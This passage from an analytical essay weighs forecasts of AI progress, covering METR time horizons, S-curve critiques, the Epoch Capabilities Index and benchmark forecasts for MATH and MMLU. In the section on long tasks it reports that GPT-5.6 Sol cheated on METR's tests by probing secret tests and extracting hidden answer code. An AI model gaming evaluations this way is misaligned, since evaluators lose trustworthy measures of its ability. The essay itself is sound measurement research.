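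The longest record gives the best estimate only if the drift has stayed constant, and it may have changed in 2024. The early data are also thin. METR did not retest the three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the figure for the whole period combines their old values with new values for all the other models.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. To make Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. With the old tasks, the fastest forecast for November 2026 would have been about 49 hours instead of 93. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but says they measure a slightly different quantity.

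In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the fitted curves too flat and raised its estimates for recent models. The correction lowered these estimates by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6 falling from about 14.5 hours to 12. The change is small compared with the error ranges, but its effect is larger in a forecast. If the estimate for Opus 4.5 fell by the full 20% and those for early 2024 didn't change, the forecast's starting point and slope would both be lower, and the fastest forecast would drop from 93 hours to about 64.

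Here are the three uncorrected forecasts, in hours, for the dates of later models:

| Model | Date | Doubling in 196.5 days | Doubling in 130.8 days | Doubling in 88.6 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 (range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | 8 | 10 | 14 | At least 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 | 17 | 28 | 11.3 to over 270 |
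| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 14 | 24 | 49 | About 40, on new tasks |

The old seven-month trend looks too slow, because Mythos Preview and Astra are both well above the slowest of the three forecasts. The Opus 4.6 result alone is not enough to establish this, since its range includes all three. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the two faster rates. The comparison with Astra is loose because nobody has published a value for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks to use as a starting point.

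A forecaster who switches to the latest rate whenever growth speeds up can also go wrong. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) looked back at arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. On that view, the best models might have reached a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached two and a quarter hours on the tasks METR used at the time. Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025 so far, which was faster than the historical rate but not the large jump those arguments predicted. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later.

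### Whether a longer task is a harder task

METR's logistic curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Going from 3 minutes to 6 should add as much difficulty as going from 3 hours to 6. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They replaced the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models. In their fuller version, they also used which models had solved each task to estimate how hard it was for AI. To test this, they divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth. Their predictions were better than those from METR's method on all twelve measures they used, although most of the gain came from models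 with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

Tasks got steadily harder as they got longer, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rose. A model that could do tasks of a few minutes was already close to doing half-hour tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

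Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. But if the relation between time and difficulty has a flat stretch, the horizon and the models' ability cannot both have grown steadily. If ability rose by the same amount every year, the horizon would grow very quickly across the flat stretch, because a small gain in ability there brings tasks many times longer within reach. If the horizon doubled at a constant rate, ability rose slowly across the flat stretch and faster afterwards.

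METR's published values are closer to a measure of ability. Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model an ability score, the α in the equation. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's assumption of a straight line seems to smooth out the flat stretch. The steady trend is therefore good evidence of steady improvement on this kind of task, and the flat stretch does not explain away the faster growth since 2024. The conversion to minutes is less reliable for models of the GPT-4 era.

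The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises with length after that. Extending METR's line to a month assumes that difficulty neither flattens again nor rises steeply between a week and a month. If it flattens, models could go from week-long to month-long tasks with little improvement. If it rises steeply, perhaps because month-long projects need planning that shorter ones don't, the horizon could stall while the models kept getting better at the same pace.

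The time a task takes people is also a poorer guide to its difficulty for AI outside software. METR found little relation between the two on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of work tasks. Where METR could estimate horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed greatly in length.

### An S-curve instead of an exponential

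*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), published in February 2026 by three University of Pennsylvania researchers, argued that the same data support a plateau. Scott Alexander cites its forecast as a failure. The paper fitted an S-curve to METR's old values for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth stops accelerating, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

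They do not state the ceiling, but it can be worked out. This type of S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and the models released around then had horizons of 94 minutes (o3) and 109 minutes (Grok 4) in METR's old values. The ceiling would therefore be between three and four hours.

Their second forecast allowed more growth. They treated a model's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from learning to reason at length before answering, and gave each its own S-curve. They put the midpoint of the basic training curve in November 2024 and the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026. This forecast stayed close to METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

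The product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time. If two abilities each grow at 50% a year, their product grows at 125% a year. When the first levels off, growth falls to 50%, and when the second does too, growth stops unless a third ability has begun to grow by then. Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential growth will end if breakthroughs stop. Alexander would probably agree, since the airspeed record he cites rose in the same way. He expects new sources of growth to keep arriving because they have until now, while Ge and colleagues think the data don't show that they will.

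Ge and colleagues report that their simple S-curve fits far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. The comparison favours the S-curve because they measured errors in minutes, which their S-curve was fitted to minimise, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. A 10% error on a horizon of 170 minutes adds 289 to the sum of squared errors, but an error of a factor of two on a horizon of 5 minutes adds at most 25, so the result depends mainly on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested all the curves on the data used to fit them.

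No test on those data could have settled the matter. The S-curve has the formula

L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 makes no difference, and the curve is almost exactly L × e^(r(t − t₀)), an exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves this early part unchanged. Early data therefore fit a ceiling of ten hours as well as one of ten thousand.

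The difference is hard to see even at the midpoint, where the S-curve is 50% below the exponential. METR's range for Opus 4.5 extends from 47% below its estimate to 128% above, so one model's result at the midpoint could not reliably show that growth had begun to slow. METR does not fit S-curves at all, for the similar reason that small changes in the data lead to very different ceilings. Such fits also tend to put the ceiling too low, as Wagenvoort found for older technologies.

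Results from later models have ruled out the low ceiling. METR published a value of 289 minutes, nearly five hours, for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date of Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper did not include it. That value was too uncertain to rule out the low ceiling, since its range started at 110 minutes. The range for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, which is above any ceiling that the simple S-curve allows.

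The two-part forecast has also done badly. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would have reached about six and a half hours in July 2026, when the two forecasts were due to diverge. Opus 4.6 had probably passed that in February, and Astra had reached about 40 hours by September. METR's original seven-month trend was too low as well. These results do not show that growth will continue, since an S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit all the measurements so far.

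### Tasks too short and models that cheat

The three forecasts for November 2026 range from 19 to 93 hours. METR calls its January 2026 tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours, so those tasks could not have confirmed or refuted any of the forecasts.

METR can locate a model's horizon only if its tasks include some the model can do and some it can't. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more. Solving one more of those five raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. If a model succeeds on more than half of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the range of the data, so the horizon is itself an extrapolation.

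This is why the range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on that result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee notes that the estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the test had run out of hard tasks.

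Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if such attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

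The two values differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of growth at one doubling every four months. The lower value matches the slowest of the three forecasts for June, and the higher value is almost ten times the fastest forecast, so the result could support nearly any view of the trend. METR considers none of these values a reliable measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. It judged on other grounds that the model was not far ahead of existing ones.

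METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 relied on five other tasks. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Such tests can show whether a model could speed up AI research, but they do not add a point to the old trend line.

The revised tasks published in November let METR measure horizons beyond 16 hours again. However, the added tasks are far longer than the old ones, and METR estimated how long they would take people, so errors in those estimates cause errors in the horizon. If experts guess 80 hours for a project that would take 40, a model that completes half of such projects gets twice the horizon it should. The revised set also includes more open-ended work, where success depends on judgment, so a program cannot check it as it can check code. When METR asked models to design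 new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A forecast of time horizons can be resolved only if the forecaster specifies in advance the set of tasks, the required success rate and the treatment of cheating. The forecast "a horizon of 93 hours by November 2026" specifies none of these. A forecast that specified all three but used the Time Horizon 1.1 task set still could not have been resolved this year, because that set had too few long tasks.

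### Time horizons on real research work

Records of AI use inside companies offer another check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is widening. Relying mainly on OpenAI's figures, he finds that the length of task its agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend implied.

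OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's logistic equation, applied to these percentages with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Naam is therefore right about the level, since Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times as long. But the horizon on OpenAI's tasks also grew quickly, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's.

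This calculation is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks, and the 50% point in March lies outside both. But it may explain why Naam found slower growth. The odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which makes the fitted curve flatter. As a result, the task length that agents complete 80% of the time grows more slowly than the length they complete half the time. Growth has been similar at both levels on METR's tasks, but someone who needs reliable work from AI cannot assume that METR's growth rate applies to that work.

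## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by combining existing scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. Unlike METR's time horizon, the index doesn't require specially timed tasks, and it covers a longer period than any single benchmark could before saturating. The best models improved about twice as fast on the ECI after early 2024 as before, so a forecaster who extrapolated the earlier trend across this structural break would have predicted only about half the later improvement.

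### How the index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic curve that METR also uses, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most tasks to passing most of them, while one with a shallow slope separates models over a wider range of ability.

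Suppose three models have taken two benchmarks between them, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The easy benchmark's difficulty is defined as 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

The scores on the easy benchmark put A's ability at 0 and B's at 2. B's score of 27% on the hard benchmark means that its ability is 1 below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. C's score of 73% means that its ability is 1 above the difficulty, or 4. B took both tests, so its scores put A and C on the same scale even though they never took the same test.

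The result depends on the slope. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the same scores would give it a difficulty of 2.5 and C an ability of only 3. Testing A on the hard benchmark would help determine the slope, because A should score about 5% if the slope is 1 and less than 1% if it is 2. The method therefore needs many models that have taken several of the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They then looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

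The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The calculation does not use release dates, so it does not force the scores to rise in a straight line over time.

One number per model summarizes benchmark performance fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted values explain 71% of the variation on average. Exceptions include a coding benchmark on which Claude models do better than their overall ability implies. Ho and colleagues also found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² of 0.85). In their formula, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the published scale, so steady growth in points corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

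### The evidence for a break

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace among the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a line with one bend to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using standard criteria (AIC and BIC) that penalise extra parameters. The bending line scored better on both, though not overwhelmingly. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, the bending line scored better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% on the other. The 90% range is 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier pace and 13 to 18 for the later one. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and estimates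 of when the bend occurred range from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence that growth got faster is much stronger than the evidence for when it did or by how much.

Epoch AI later fitted separate straight lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to all other models. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. With data up to 1 September 2026, the records set by reasoning models rise by 14 points a year and those set by other models by 6. The reasoning line also starts 4.7 points above the other, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace. The best single line with a bend has its bend five months before the first reasoning model, possibly because such a line cannot jump and may have to steepen early to fit the later points.

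But reasoning models may not fully explain the change, because the 6-point average covers very uneven progress. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The early scores are uncertain by several points, but they suggest that progress had sped up before reasoning models arrived, or at least did not depend entirely on them. The choice between the two fits matters little for forecasting, since both put the current pace at 14 to 15 points a year.

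### Other curves and other measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves. In the formulas below, t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump and change pace |
| Line with an optional bend | One line, or two that meet | Changes pace once at most |
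| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up by the same amount every year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up faster for higher p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Speeds up by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI tested the curves with repeated hindcasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, measured the forecast errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It did the same for indices built from mathematics benchmarks and from WeirdML, a coding benchmark, and for the logarithm of METR's time horizon. It also prepared each data set in four ways. In one, it filled in the days between record-setting models with a sloping line, so that more frequent releases would not look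 like faster progress.

The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data. Separating reasoning models from others gave the best forecasts for the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the rest. But Epoch AI could hardly have thought of that split before reasoning models existed, so its success does not show that a forecaster could have used it in time. Several of the accelerating curves also did well, so a forecaster cannot tell from the data whether growth has settled at a faster constant pace or is still speeding up. Over several years, those two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

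WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The measures that did show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily reward a model for getting it right. Progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

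### How soon a faster pace can be detected

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which they knew the true pace. They simulated models whose ability rose steadily and then twice as fast, and benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the old pace. A typical run had 60 models a year, each tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then fitted a line with one bend to the best models' estimated abilities, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was more than a set multiple of the first.

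With moderate noise, the method detected a doubled pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations where the pace never changed. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period covered. Suppose progress has really sped up in 10 of 100 cases, and the method detects all 10. At the average rate, it would also report about 34 false accelerations among the other 90, so less than a quarter of its detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

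The same method, applied to the real data since 2023, finds a break in April 2024 and a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under the preset twofold threshold. Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowers the speed-up to about 1.7 times. This result is weak evidence by itself because of the method's false alarm rate, but the faster pace has now lasted more than two years, which strengthens the case for a break.

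### A forecast from early 2024

Suppose a forecaster at the end of February 2024 had predicted the best ECI score for November 2025 by extending the existing trend. The record was then 126.6, held by Claude 3 Opus. At the 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period before the break, the best score would have reached 140.9 by 18 November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that day, scored 154.0. The forecast would have been 13 points too low, which is about ten months of progress at the faster pace. Using the link to METR's measure, the forecast time horizon would have been nearly eight times too short.

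This calculation gives the forecaster a growth rate that Epoch AI estimated later. With only the six record-setting models up to February 2024, the answer depends on what the forecaster makes of the preceding year, when the best score hardly moved:

| Assumption in February 2024 | Points per year | Forecast for November 2025 | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slow year is a dip below a fixed line | 9.0 | 145.4 | 8.6 |
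| The lost ground is permanent, but the old pace resumes | 10.1 | 144.0 | 10.0 |
| The slow pace continues | 0.8 | 127.9 | 26.1 |

All three forecasts are too low, and the worst is from the forecaster who decided that progress had reached a plateau and extended that plateau. The exercise is somewhat artificial because Epoch AI calculated these scores later and the early ones are rough, with a 90% range of 115 to 133 for GPT-4.

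A forecast made a few months later would have been much more accurate. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and their forecast for the following year was only slightly too low. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had already made the trend line steeper by that September.

### Growth since the break

The highest score on the index has risen steadily since September 2024. In Epoch AI's data, it rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. All 13 reasoning models that set a record were within 2.2 points of the fitted line, which is about two months of progress.

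The pace measured up to December 2025 can be tested more fairly against later scores. Extending that pace of 15.5 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154.0 gives 162.6 for 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That model scored 162.5. The pace from before the break would have given 158.6. Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as new results come in, and has since lowered Gemini 3 Pro's to 153.1. Starting from that score, the forecast would have been 161.7. The forecast was good either way, but it covered less than seven months.

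By 1 September 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Claude Fable 5, and its score was 2.7 points below the line. This gap does not indicate a slowdown, because the best score always falls behind the line between releases, and it was 3.8 points below just before Gemini 3 Pro was released.

The line reaches a score of 170 on 1 January 2027, and Epoch AI's 90% range for a record-setting model at that date is 166 to 176. The range covers uncertainty in the scores and scatter around the line, but not a change in pace, so a forecast that allows for another break like the one in 2024 needs a wider range.

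The pace could change if training compute grew more slowly. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes in the same family to estimate how much extra compute improves ability. They concluded that better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. That accounts for a little over half of the average yearly gain in their data, and larger training runs account for the rest. The split is very rough, since the yearly reduction could be anywhere from none to fiftyfold.

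### Whether equal steps are equal gains

The index can show a change of pace only if a one-point gain represents the same improvement in capability at 125 as at 155. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that it doesn't. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has found a comparable unit for capability. A higher ECI is good evidence that one model is better than another, but much weaker evidence of how much better it is.

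The size of a gain in ability depends on the curve used to convert scores into abilities. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 73% to 88% as equal gains of one unit. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores equally well. On that line, the first gain is about one and a half times as large as the second. Lewis considers this a minor problem because any reasonable curve gives broadly similar results. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models, and "twice as fast" has no definite meaning.

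The time horizon has a natural unit, minutes, but Lewis doubts that it measures capability in equal steps either. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If each additional minute were an equal gain in capability, the gain between those two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

He also questions whether the 2024 acceleration in the time horizon confirms the one in the ECI. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. If the index came to depend more on such tests just as reasoning models arrived, it would rise faster even if general ability did not. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks published since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's task set also combines different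 kinds of task, with very short software actions at the easy end and longer tasks after them. Progress on it speeds up at about the point where models move from one kind to the other. WeirdML, a single benchmark that doesn't combine tasks in this way, shows no acceleration.

Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive". Newer benchmarks may have steeper slopes, in which case the method already corrects for them and the acceleration is real. Older benchmarks may also appear to have shallower slopes because most of the models in the data score near the maximum. He did not recalculate the index with only older or only newer benchmarks, because with so few scores left, noise might hide even a real acceleration.

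Several readers replied on the forum where he posted the essay. One wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. Another argued that the ECI and the time horizon measure the same progress in different units, so a straight line on one and an exponential on the other do not conflict. A third pointed out that temperature scales also rest on convention, and that engineers judge a measure by whether it predicts the outcomes they care about.

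Ho and colleagues had run two checks on the choice of benchmarks. First, they recalculated the trend 100 times with randomly chosen benchmarks, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, around their main estimate of 0.55. Second, they found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which AI companies report results than on other benchmarks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These checks make it less likely that a few benchmarks or deliberate training for the tests produced the overall trend. They do not address Lewis's point about 2024, because a random selection of benchmarks would contain the same shift towards reasoning.

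Forecasters can still extrapolate the index even if its points are not equal steps in capability, because a model either will or will not score 170 by a given date, though the forecast depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI adds before then. The objection does undermine the inference that another 20 points would be as large an advance as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

### A longer record of progress

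The ECI data cover less than five years. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) looked at AI research over several decades and found exponential growth at roughly constant rates. The yearly numbers of papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while available computing power doubled about every two.

They explain the gap with a standard economic formula:

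output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. The exponents come from the accounts of American research organisations, where employees' pay makes up about 80% of the value produced. If computing power doubles every two years, K raised to the power of 0.2 doubles every ten years, before counting any growth in the number of researchers.

To measure AI performance over a longer period, Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from 8,858 combinations of a task and a data set. It works like a stock market index, and it rises both when a model sets a new record and when researchers introduce a new test, so it partly measures how much research is being done. The index doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers, and its growth has also sped up in recent years. This is compatible with the straight lines on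 the ECI because the two indices use different units.

They attribute the faster growth to AI taking a larger share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. Douglas and Verstyuk had assumed a constant share, and their formula fits the performance index better if the computing power used for AI grew as fast as training compute. If they are right, part of the recent pace is temporary, because AI's share of computing cannot rise forever.

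## Single benchmarks and the forecasts made about them

Most published forecasts of AI progress concern one benchmark at a time, because anyone can look up the score. But a benchmark has a top score, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Forecasters therefore have a short record to extrapolate from, and scores have little room left to rise. Forecasters badly underestimated progress in 2021, came fairly close for 2025 and were too low again for 2026. Several of these forecasts are hard to grade because the benchmark turned out to be faulty or changed before the deadline.

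### Why a bounded score cannot follow a straight line

If a score rose by the same number of points every year, it would eventually pass 100%, so a straight line must fail at some point. It usually fails much earlier. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 on the kind of ability scale that the ECI uses, and the best model's ability rises by exactly 2 units a year:

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in points |
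|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | – |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 99.8% | 1.6 |

Ability improves at the same pace throughout, but someone who looks only at the scores will see a test models cannot do, then a sudden jump, then a plateau. A straight line through the scores for years 0 and 1 gives 5% for year 3, but the actual score is 50%. A line through years 2 and 3 gives 126% for year 5.

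The logistic transformation avoids this by replacing the score p with its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This reverses the logistic curve, turning the scores in the table back into abilities, so 12% becomes −2 and 88% becomes 2. The forecaster extends a straight line through the log-odds and converts the result back into a score with the logistic curve, which approaches 100% but never passes it.

Epoch AI's data on three mathematics benchmarks have the same shape. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains problems for strong high-school competitors, and FrontierMath contains extremely hard problems whose answers a program can check.

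| Model | Release | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 144 | – | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

Scores on OTIS Mock AIME rose 6 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 40 points in the next three months. In log-odds, those gains are about 2.0 and 2.5. Progress did speed up, since the second gain took a fifth of the time, but models improved much more in the first period than the raw scores suggest. Meanwhile, GSM8K scores were already so high that they could barely rise further, and FrontierMath scores had barely begun to rise.

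Log-odds are unreliable near the ends of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, going from one right answer to two adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 50 to 51 adds 0.04. One lucky answer at the bottom can look like substantial progress, and a score of zero has no log-odds. This is a problem because forecasts are most useful when a benchmark is new and scores are low.

The true limits may also differ from 0% and 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%. If some of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model will fall short of 100%. A forecaster can adjust for both by replacing the score with (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor), but then has to estimate the ceiling. With a floor of 0%, a score of 81% has log-odds of 1.45 if the ceiling is 100% and 2.60 if it is 87%.

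### Single tasks and averages

An average score over many tasks is easier to forecast than the score on a single task. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) used training compute to predict scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, his forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset, had a mean error of 6 percentage points. His forecasts for individual tasks had a mean error of 18 points, though they were still better than chance.

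Performance on each task jumps at a level of ability specific to that task. If the jumps are spread out, some tasks are always in the middle of theirs, and early jumps offset late ones. They offset each other less when a new training method improves many tasks at once. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) looked for small groups of BIG-bench tasks that could stand in for the whole collection. One group of four included five-digit subtraction and the past tense of irregular verbs, which suggests how varied such a group has to be.

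Training compute is currently growing about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Owen's forecast errors are for models whose compute was already known, so a forecast for a calendar date would also have error from misjudging compute.

### The forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool per question. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems created by Steinhardt's group, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

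Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results. The best MATH score was 6.9% in 2021. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the outcome was 50.3%. For MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the outcome was about 68%. Both outcomes were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. They had expected models to pass 50% on MATH only in 2025, which Steinhardt had already found surprisingly optimistic.

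The MATH forecast was also far off when measured in log-odds. The forecasters expected a rise of 0.7, and the actual rise was 2.6. The limit Hypermind's software set on how wide a distribution they could enter does not explain the miss. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, and a model reached that score in 2022.

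The size of the error depended heavily on timing, however. Google published the result from its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for. If Google had published a day later, the best score on that date would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 too low. On the other two benchmarks, progress was somewhat faster than forecast in recognising actions in videos and somewhat slower in classifying images altered to fool the model.

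Forecasts for June 2023 were better. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the best MATH score had risen to 69.6%. He had registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and the outcomes fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again badly underestimated MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated at the time that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

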